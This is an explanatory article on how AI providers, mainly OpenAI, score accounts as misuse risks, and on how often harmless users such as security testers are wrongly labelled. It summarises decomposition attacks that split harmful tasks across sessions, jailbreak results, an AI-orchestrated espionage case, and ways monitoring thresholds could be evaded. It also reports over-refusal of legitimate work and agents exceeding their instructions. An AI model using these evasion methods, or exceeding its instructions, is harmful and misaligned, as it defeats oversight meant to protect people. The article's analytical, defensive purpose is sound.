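# Consequences of AI providers scoring users as misuse risks

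## Why AI providers assess accounts as well as single requests

Misuse risk scoring means estimating how likely a user is to cause harm with an AI model, based on their account activity. Companies that run large AI models do this alongside an older check that judges each request by itself. They may refuse more requests from an account with a high estimate, monitor it more closely and, in serious cases, suspend or ban it. The practice has grown as models have become more capable in computer security and biology, the two fields where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concentrates its account-level checks.

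A session is one conversation in which a user sends the model prompts, such as questions, documents or instructions, and the model responds. Unless the product has a memory feature, the model starts each session without information from earlier ones. Providers check these exchanges with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible cyber misuse". A classifier typically computes a number for each text. If the number is above a threshold set by the provider, the system acts, for example by blocking the response or sending it to a slower and more careful check. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent work.

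A provider groups requests by account, a record with a login, a means of payment and a history. An account does not always correspond to a person, because many businesses build a model into their own products through an API (application programming interface, a channel for requests from software). The account then belongs to the business, which is the API customer, and the provider may know nothing about the end users typing the requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for such businesses, recommends sending a safety identifier, a code for the individual end user, with each request. This makes it less likely that one person's misuse causes everyone else to lose access.

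### A lawful user who resembles an attacker

A hospital might pay a freelance security tester to break into its network before an intruder does, under a contract that lists which systems the tester may attack and on which dates. Over three weeks, the tester might ask an AI model to summarize what the hospital's public servers reveal about themselves, write a password-reset email for a staff phishing drill, build a matching login page, and check whether a known software flaw works against one of the servers. These requests are dual-use, meaning that the answers could serve legitimate or harmful work. An intruder would want the same four things. The contract distinguishes the tester from an intruder, but the provider has no reliable way to see it.

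Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, which describes the company's program for security professionals, OpenAI calls testing live production systems highly dual-use and concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

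Attackers can look like security testers, too. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an intruder who claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards firms pay to people who report flaws. The intruder claimed payouts of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the intruder was also extorting. A provider that took bounty payments as proof of good faith would have misjudged this intruder.

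### The limits of judging one request at a time

A person with a harmful project can split it into requests that each look harmless and send them to the model separately, in different sessions or from different accounts. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A classifier that checks one message at a time has little evidence of the attack, because the harm comes from combining the requests.

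In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting a question into fragments helps an attacker. They assembled 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused, then had a weak, unrestricted model put fragments of each question to a strong, guarded one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the questions when asked outright but 42% of the fragments. With GPT-5 as the guarded model, the share of questions the attacker got right rose from 1.3% to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but the rise is far too large to come from guessing alone.

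The same team then tried to detect the fragments, measuring success by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on fragments and 0.71 on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Training it on examples of the attacks it would face raised the scores to 0.76 for fragments and 0.89 for jailbreaks, so fragments were still harder to detect.

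Assessing users worked better than assessing single prompts. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each simulated user's history and had a language model judge them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small fine-tuned classifier, so the value of the history depends on how well the judge can interpret it. However, when attackers hid their fragments among harmless queries, false positives (harmless users classed as misuse risks) rose significantly for every classifier the team tried.

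Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which the operators broke their work into small technical tasks. "Each query looked legitimate in isolation," Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*. Brown and colleagues cite the man who set off a car bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, who had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. But that example also shows why misuse is hard to spot, because a great many people must have asked about fireworks in Arizona, and the question looks sinister only to someone who knows about the bombing.

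Providers could make the single-request check strict enough to refuse the fragments of a harmful task, but attackers choose fragments that ordinary users also ask for, so those users would be refused too. Account-level assessment could avoid this by letting providers answer dual-use questions for most people and tighten the rules only where an account's history gives cause for concern. Timing is difficult because the provider has to act after enough evidence has built up but before the attacker has everything. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), research has almost exclusively studied whether to block a run of activity rather than when to block it.

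### Magnet: counting what an account has accumulated

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) ran the most direct test of looking across sessions. They had experts list the components of two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. They then requested the same components in one message, over several turns of one conversation, and in separate sessions. They tested each combination of goal and method 20 times on each of nine models, for a total of 1,080 runs. A language model scored each result against a checklist, and a result with at least half the points counted as a success.

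The average success rate was 18.7% for a single message, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% across sessions, but results varied considerably between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not meaningfully easier to exploit across sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the incendiary device. Isak and Dressman claim only that the method works on some models, which is enough for their argument because an attacker can choose the model.

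Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of capabilities for each user ID. Experts first list the capabilities, such as a working form that captures passwords, and state which ones each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the AI's outputs, not the user's messages, and adds any listed capabilities found in those outputs to the user's inventory. Magnet flags the user once the inventory contains a set fraction of the capabilities that any one type of attack requires.

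Suppose an attack needs five components and Magnet raises a flag once its inventory holds four of them. One session yields components 1 and 2, forty harmless sessions add nothing, a later session yields 2 and 4, and another yields 5. The inventory then holds 1, 2, 4 and 5, so Magnet raises a flag, although no session contained more than two components.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session alone and with a "compression" detector that keeps only a user's 20 most suspicious messages. The test set had 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and harmless activity. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks, recall is the share of attacks the detector caught, and F1 combines the two. Magnet's precision and the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, based on an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless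 scenarios.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

These results strongly support looking across sessions, since both detectors that did so caught at least 46 more attacks than the one that did not. The evidence for Magnet's particular way of tracking history is weaker, because it caught only five more attacks than the compression detector. Magnet was less affected when an attacker flooded the history with copies of the messages from one session, which cut the compression detector's recall from 59% to 43%. Both cross-session detectors also flagged about twice as many harmless cases as the single-session one. The numbers are tiny, but real traffic contains far more harmless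 users than attackers, so even a small false-alarm rate matters.

The hospital's tester would probably fare badly. Magnet deliberately ignores the user's stated purpose, because anyone can claim to be a student or a consultant, and after three weeks the tester's inventory would look much like a phishing gang's. Isak and Dressman propose treating intent as a separate signal that a provider can weigh alongside capability, but they do not test that combination. Their harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks, and they describe no group of professional testers among them. The inventory also never shrinks, so a tester who ran a phishing drill in spring would begin the autumn contract with most of it already filled in.

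The detector also misses attacks that no expert has broken down in advance, and it assumes that an attacker stays on one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest that to follow someone across accounts, a provider would need signals that are harder to multiply, such as payment cards, device fingerprints or IP addresses. Those signals would also cause mistakes, because colleagues and families share them.

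### From misuse indicators to account review

The idea of assessing accounts predates ChatGPT. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies renting out face recognition, translation and similar tools over an API watch for "misuse indicators", patterns in a customer's usage that would justify a closer look. A very high rate of face-detection requests might indicate mass surveillance, and repeated searches for one face might indicate that the customer was tracking an individual. A provider could also compare customers with their own past behavior and with each other. Providers already had much of the data because they counted requests for billing.

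Javadi and colleagues stressed that such patterns would often only indicate possible misuse, not establish it. They also had legal doubts. Under European data protection law, a provider that monitored sensitive personal data would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned, but it could not identify them without processing the data first. European law also protected online hosts from liability for illegal material as long as they stayed passive and did not know about it. A provider that looked for such material might lose this protection, so the team thought some might prefer to "play dumb".

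OpenAI has since taken the opposite approach. According to *Safety checks*, its documentation for API customers, it began with GPT-5 to sort requests by risk and act against organizations that repeatedly reached high levels. By September 2026, OpenAI was treating the combination of "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" as a separate threat in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document that accompanies a model). Current systems use language models to read what individuals write, whereas Javadi and colleagues had imagined counting the requests of corporate customers.

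According to the same document, OpenAI may act on dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation toward harm. A penetration test also escalates by design, from looking to probing to breaking in. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had already admitted that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

### Flag, score, label, sanction and identity

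Suppose a classifier marks the tester's phishing email as risky. That mark is a flag, an automated finding about one request or response, and it doesn't establish anything about the tester. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

A misuse risk score is an estimate about the account, which the provider builds from flags and other signals. Fifteen flags in three weeks would presumably raise the tester's score, though OpenAI's system cards mention risk thresholds without giving figures. If the provider then gives the account a lasting status such as "higher risk", that status is a risk label, and it changes how the provider handles the tester's later requests. It can also affect requests unrelated to the original concern. In June 2026 OpenAI told users that, after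 many risky requests, it might temporarily run extra checks on everything an account sent, including requests that had nothing to do with security or biology.

The sanction is the action the provider takes against the account, which can be anything from slower answers to a ban. A suspension could end while the label stays in force, and an account could have a label for weeks with no effect the tester can notice.

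Verifying a tester's identity helps a provider decide whom to trust with sensitive work, but it does not show what the tester is currently doing. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that proving one's identity does not by itself give access to the company's specialist cyber models. Someone other than the verified person may also be using the account. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's AI credentials and used them for about three weeks against other organizations. Harmful instructions can also be hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user, and the resulting activity still becomes part of that user's history.

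Both the accuracy of the label and its effects matter to the tester, and even an accurate label can have harmful effects. For example, it might drive an attacker to a freely downloadable model that no provider monitors. If the label is mistaken, the tester might lose the hospital's contract. Tests like Magnet's measure only accuracy. There is little direct evidence of how labels affect AI users, and most of what researchers know comes from older labels, including criminal records, police risk lists, hospital flags, credit files and platform bans.

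## How accounts are scored and what a high score triggers

OpenAI explains its process in its models' system cards and in help pages for customers. The process starts with automated monitors that check each exchange while the model is answering.

### Checking each exchange as it happens

The hospital's security tester might ask GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, to check whether a known flaw works against one of the hospital's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that first determines whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. This topical classifier does not distinguish good purposes from bad, so a student's question about computer viruses could trigger it as easily as an attacker's.

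If the classifier detects either subject, the system passes the exchange to a second monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model is trained to identify which category of threat, if any, a response belongs to. The system blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

Sol and Terra, a cheaper related model, have a further check for higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers monitor patterns of numbers inside the model as it writes, instead of the finished text. If a pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending the answer while a separate check examines it. The system then resumes or blocks the answer, and sends any concerning conversation to the safety reasoner.

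These monitors block some requests that the model itself would have answered. For users without trusted access, they restrict the use of AI agents to search for software flaws on a large scale and the chaining of exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws). In biology, they restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or improving a method for growing a toxin.

OpenAI tested the monitors on difficult cases drawn from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations. The monitors caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases. These rates could be quite different in ordinary traffic because OpenAI chose hard examples. The system card doesn't give the share of harmless conversations that the monitors wrongly flagged.

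The closest figure comes from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group whose results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra, the more powerful model that followed in September, refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, so the 4.7% is not a false-flag rate, but it does show that stricter safeguards made the model less helpful to harmless users.

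The number of blocks has also risen. OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol stop about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder benign users. If more blocks mean more flags, a security tester doing the same work would have accumulated flags faster after July 2026.

Determined attackers can still get past these monitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many forbidden requests) in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, the institute could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and got live feedback on the classifiers' outputs. An attacker without those advantages would probably need many more attempts, and account-level review can detect a long run of failed attempts.

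### From flags to a review of the account

When an account reaches a defined risk threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity, OpenAI may escalate it to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The GPT-5.6 card gives repeated attempts at exploit chaining as an example of what can count against an account. Its biology example is repeated attempts to get practical instructions that OpenAI's policy forbids.

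In describing this process, OpenAI says it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's overall potential for misuse, but it doesn't list the signals or explain how much each one counts. A threshold requires some measure that an account can exceed, but OpenAI doesn't use the term "misuse risk score." It might compute a single number for each account, keep separate numbers for the two fields, or apply a set of rules. It also doesn't give the thresholds, the share of reviews that involve a person, or how often a review clears the user.

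Providers have a good reason to keep some details of their scoring systems secret. An attacker who knew that the twentieth flag in a week led to a review could stop at nineteen. But providers could publish error rates without helping attackers avoid detection. If OpenAI disclosed that a tenth of the accounts it restricted turned out to belong to harmless users, customers would know much better how far to trust the system.

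After a review, OpenAI can choose from several responses:

- monitor the account more closely
- move it to a configuration that blocks more responses
- prompt the user to apply for trusted access
- restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities
- suspend or ban it, in cases of higher concern

The provider's choice of response depends on the product and the circumstances, so an account need not go through these responses in order. They also differ in how noticeable they are to the user. The tester would certainly notice a ban and would probably notice more blocked answers, but might never find out about closer monitoring. The prompt to apply for trusted access is unusual because it treats the flagged user as someone who may have a legitimate need, though it leaves the user to prove it.

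OpenAI calls account-level enforcement coarse because automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Its answer in both the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards is to expand trusted access. Restricting an account is also coarse because it can affect work that wasn't flagged. If OpenAI withdrew advanced cyber capabilities from the tester because of the phishing drill, the tester could also lose help fixing the hospital's servers.

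Anthropic also warns users of Claude and bans some of them. Microsoft gives businesses that use Azure, its cloud service, a ranking of the end users who may be abusing their applications, so the businesses can investigate before restricting anyone.

### Astra's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts

OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities are called the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model that the company placed at the framework's highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened the safeguards, and one of the changes applies specifically to accounts with a risk label.

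For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described stricter treatment of an account as blocking more responses. For Astra, it also trained the model to use two refusal boundaries. OpenAI applies the standard boundary to most users and a more conservative one to accounts "assessed as higher risk". Under the conservative boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber scenarios that the standard policy typically allows.

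The standard policy is fairly permissive about everyday security work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists cybersecurity education, debugging, automating a company's security operations and searching code for flaws under human direction as allowed dual-use tasks. OpenAI updated the policy for Astra but has not published a list of what a higher-risk account loses. It also has not published results for defensive tasks under the stricter boundary, so outsiders cannot tell how much legitimate work the higher-risk label prevents.

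OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary for biology, which the company can turn on in high-risk scenarios. With the boundary on, the model scored 0.977 out of 1 on a measure of how safely it responds. The score is evidence that the boundary restricts the model, but a model could also score high on safety by refusing too much.

As part of the same change, OpenAI has "expanded the context" of its monitoring systems for higher-risk users to catch the kinds of cyber abuse that the stricter boundary covers. It does not define "context" here. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, mentions improving how its safeguards handle context from across conversations, so the monitors probably take in more of the account's history.

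More context could help or harm the tester. A monitor that reads earlier conversations might find the contract and the list of systems the tester is allowed to attack. It might also find the phishing email from two weeks before and treat a routine question as more suspicious because of it. Because the label widens the search, a labeled account may also produce more flags than an unlabeled one that behaves the same way. OpenAI has not said whether it corrects for this when it decides if an account is still high risk.

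The Astra card describes a similar use of history for conversations about self-harm and violence. A system that OpenAI calls "safety context" combines safety signals from different conversations to help the model recognize a dangerous situation that no single message reveals. History can therefore support a more careful answer to a vulnerable person as well as a restriction on a suspected attacker.

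Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Work can also be interrupted without OpenAI suspecting the user, because Astra has a misalignment monitor that checks whether the AI agent is exceeding its user's instructions, for example by deleting files the user never mentioned. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

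OpenAI has not extended Astra's safeguards to every later model. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released in late September, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so the consequences of a label may depend on which model the person is using. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI released those two models in November and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. This adjustment applies to risky requests from any account and is separate from the stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts.

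### Checks that follow an account from one product to another

As a milder measure, OpenAI can run an extra safety check on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra from an account that has recently made many potentially risky requests. In June 2026, shortly before GPT-5.6 came to ChatGPT, OpenAI told users that these checks could apply across ChatGPT and Codex. If the tester spent a morning examining exploits in Codex, a request for help with an invoice in ChatGPT that afternoon might take longer.

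During a check, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks. If the answer passes, it appears after a delay. Otherwise, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. The user may also get a button that sends the same request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model without the extra check. Switching models would hardly matter for the invoice, but for a difficult security analysis the tester would have to choose between waiting and getting a worse answer.

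When a check blocks the answer to an allowed request, OpenAI advises the user to try again with a narrower scope and leave out exploit details that a defensive task doesn't need. This is sensible advice for one blocked request, but it could backfire on an account already under extra checks, because new risky activity can prolong those checks and OpenAI does not explain whether a reworded attempt counts as risky. Giving the answer a thumbs-down won't immediately remove the checks.

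### How one end user can cost a business its access

Account-level enforcement is harder when the account belongs to a business. Suppose a company sells 20,000 biology students a study assistant that runs on OpenAI's API, and one student keeps asking how to make a dangerous toxin. Unless the company labels its traffic by user, OpenAI sees one customer sending both ordinary homework questions and alarming ones.

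Under its general API rules, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning if an organization repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. If the risky requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. The company would then have about a week to find the student among 20,000 users. OpenAI does not specify whether its thresholds depend on the number of risky requests or their share of all traffic. If they depend on the number, a large customer could reach them just because many harmless students occasionally ask borderline questions.

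Safety identifiers are meant to solve this problem, as long as each student's code stays the same across requests. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing the student's email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a string of characters. OpenAI can then link a student's requests without receiving the student's name or email address. The company sending the requests must include the code separately in each of OpenAI's APIs, because it doesn't carry over between them.

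When users have identifiers, OpenAI can start with a mild measure against one person, such as delaying their answers until an extra check is complete. It blocks the identifier from its models altogether for a violation identified with high confidence. The current rules allow this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

OpenAI has separate rules for models it rates High or Critical in cybersecurity, and may temporarily revoke access to them when suspicious activity exceeds its thresholds. If a business sends identifiers for its users, OpenAI can revoke access for only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access, including people who have never sent a risky request and may not know that the product runs on an OpenAI model.

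Some businesses have a Zero Data Retention arrangement, which limits OpenAI's storage of their data. OpenAI adds blocks on their individual requests, which can cause an error partway through an answer. These customers still face account-level limits if enough suspicious activity builds up.

An identifier is only as accurate as the business's own user records. If ten people at a clinic share a login, OpenAI sees them as one person, and a block meant for one affects all ten. A blocked user might open a second account with the business and receive a new identifier. OpenAI asks businesses to prevent this, and an organization whose users keep violating OpenAI's policies can lose access even if it has sent identifiers. This gives businesses a reason to monitor their own users and to be careful about whom they let back in.

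### Trusted access as the opposite label

Trusted access is also a lasting status that changes how OpenAI handles later requests, but it loosens restrictions. Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security work, has a Blue tier for defensive tasks such as examining malware and checking patches, and a Red tier for advanced security assessments and controlled research into software flaws. When the tiers launched in August 2026, Axios reported that Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails.

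OpenAI measured the effect of this status by giving models the same kinds of security task with and without Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often each model completed the tasks, according to the Astra card. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, and red-teaming is a simulated attack that tests a system's defenses.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
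|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The hospital's tester does both of these things as part of the job. An ordinary account without a risk label would get very little help with them, so not having a trusted label matters more for this work than having a risk label. The stricter boundary would instead affect the more routine security tasks that OpenAI normally permits. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Blue, which OpenAI sees as evidence that the program remains limited to authorized defensive work.

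OpenAI assesses applicants for access by their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen broader cybersecurity. The last criterion does not measure whether an applicant is dangerous, so a small security firm could be honest and still look less valuable than a large one. Paying for OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval, and OpenAI restricts access for what it considers high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

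Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to approved businesses and other organizations, with a few exceptions. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI no longer offered reduced refusals on its newest models to people who had only Blue.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
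| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organizations approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A freelance tester with Blue could therefore get more help from GPT-6 Sol but would normally face the same safeguards as everyone else on Astra. The contract with the hospital would count in the tester's favor, since OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But members may not share their access with customers or other outsiders, so the tester could not include it in the service to the hospital.

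The biology program, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is for vetted organizations. OpenAI examines the institution and the intended use, then allows some higher-risk dual-use work. An independent researcher without an eligible institution would have difficulty getting access, even for harmless research. Neither program removes monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help.

OpenAI applies the trusted label much more narrowly than the risk label. Extra checks can cover every request to certain models and carry over from Codex to ChatGPT. Daybreak approval applies only to a particular person or service using a particular model and product in a particular workspace or project. It is also off by default. An administrator has to enable it for the organization's users or projects, and in the Codex app the user then has to switch it on before making a request.

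A mistaken risk label can affect most of what a person does with OpenAI's models, while a correct trusted label helps only where OpenAI has approved it and someone has turned it on. There is a sound security reason to limit the trusted label. OpenAI's list of threats for Astra includes compromised trusted identities, and a thief who took over a trusted account would get far more help from it than from an ordinary one. Individual members must therefore turn on Advanced Account Security, a stronger form of login protection, to use Daybreak Blue.

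## How many harmless users are labeled by mistake

OpenAI expects the cybersecurity checks on its API to affect "only a small portion of traffic". That could still involve many people, and most of them could be harmless. Without published error rates, rough estimates of how many labels are wrong have to come from calculations based on how rare misuse is, tests of similar detectors, and the record of one large government system.

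### Why most labels can be wrong when misuse is rare

Anyone deciding how to act on a label needs to know its precision, the share of labeled users who are misusers. Precision depends on recall (the share of misusers the system labels), the false positive rate (the share of harmless users it labels), and the base rate (the share of all users who are misusers).

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom would use its model to cause serious harm. Its classifier labels 80% of these people as misusers (its recall), along with 0.1% of harmless users (its false positive rate). It therefore labels 800 misusers correctly and about 100,000 harmless users by mistake, so only about 0.8% of the users it labels are misusers (its precision).

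The label "higher risk" would still be accurate in the sense that a labeled user would be about 800 times as likely as the average user to be a misuser. But more than 99% of labeled users would be harmless.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the base rate. If 100,000 of the accounts belonged to misusers, the same classifier would have a precision of about 44%. Providers can't know the true number of misusers, and it changes with the definition of misuse, since people who want a phishing email are presumably far more common than people who could shut down a hospital. OpenAI notes a similar problem in its forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break content rules, saying that its automatic labels may have limited precision, "especially for low prevalence behaviors".

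Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relationship into one formula. The likelihood ratio, LR, is recall divided by the false positive rate, and π is the base rate:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

In the example, the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 0.1%, or 800. For half the labels to be correct, it would have to be 99,999. With the same recall, the classifier could wrongly label no more than eight in every million harmless users. Pollanen studies the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. Those tools appear to have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6, and at a base rate of 3% they would need 32 for half their "high risk" labels to be correct. An AI provider's classifier could have a much higher likelihood ratio than a court's tool and still get a larger share of its labels wrong, because the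 misuse it is meant to detect is much rarer than violent crime before trial.

Pollanen also proves that recalibration (rescaling scores to match observed frequencies) can't solve the problem. Seeing "0.8%" next to an account instead of "higher risk" would help a reviewer, but the system would still label the same people.

Tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases don't show how many flagged users would be harmless when misusers are rare. Magnet, the cross-session detector, achieved its high precision in such a test. At the same error rates, it would flag about 3.6 million harmless users among 100 million accounts, along with 750 of the 1,000 misusers. The 3.6 million figure may be a little high, since the harmless cases in Magnet's test included failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than most people's conversations.

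*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much precision drops when attacks are rare, for software that detects when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. With attacks at 2%, precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against harmless cases that resembled attacks. A provider that tested its classifier mostly on requests about homework and recipes would therefore underestimate how often it flags security testers by mistake.

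Models with the same F1 score can also have very different false positive rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simulated company, where language models looked for employees who misused their access. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80 for their verdicts, but DeepSeek escalated three people and had a false positive rate of 2.1% on normal activity, while Llama escalated 41 people and had a rate of 81.3%.

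### What a second review adds

A second review can remove most of the wrong labels. Suppose it upholds 90% of the correct labels in the example and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Misusers | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Labeled by the classifier | 800 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Upheld by the second review | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |

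This is a large improvement, but more than half of the remaining labels are still wrong. At ten minutes per account, human reviewers would also need about 17,000 hours, which gives the provider a reason to automate most of the reviews.

The calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, meaning the reviewer is no more likely to mislabel a harmless account that the classifier mislabeled than any other harmless account. This is unlikely if both look at the same evidence. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 wrongly labeled users are people like the hospital's tester, whose histories resemble an attacker's, and the reviewer upholds half of those labels. If the reviewer clears 99% of the other 90,000 users, about 5,900 harmless users remain labeled and precision is only 11%. If the reviewer upheld all 100,000 wrong labels, precision would be below 1%.

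Providers can make the stages more independent by giving the reviewer different information, such as the tester's contract. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should make one attack less likely to defeat both, and it could also help keep one innocent request from triggering both. OpenAI has not said whether it separates the stages of its account reviews this way.

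Waiting for several flags before labeling an account helps when false alarms are unrelated to each other, because most people are very unlikely to get two in a week. But a security tester who spends the week on a phishing drill could easily get ten, all for the same reason.

False flags also accumulate over time. If a harmless user has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged each week, independent of other weeks, they have about a 5% chance of being flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.999^52 ≈ 0.051). Among 100 million such users, that would be about 5 million people. If the classifier instead kept flagging the same people because of their work, far fewer people would be flagged, but they would be flagged almost every week.

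### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed the cases, so the error rate is unusually well documented.

*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked, based on the complaint by people it had targeted. MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers reported. Employers often gave wages for a whole quarter, and MiDAS averaged them over every week. If a person earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight weeks, MiDAS would assume an income of $500 in each of the 13 weeks and treat the honest reports as a discrepancy.

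The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire without explaining what had caused the suspicion. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked, because the system was examining claims up to six years old. Anyone who did not answer within ten days was found guilty by default. Justia's summary of the appeals court decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), also describes unreturned questionnaires leading to fraud findings. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the bills were regularly between $10,000 and $50,000.

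Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the widely quoted result of an early review, which examined some of the state's unemployment fraud findings and found 93% of them wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total.

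The investigators clearly helped, but they often started from the same bad data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in the agency's unfinished review of cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. A second stage of review, even by a person, can repeat the first stage's mistakes if it accepts the same evidence.

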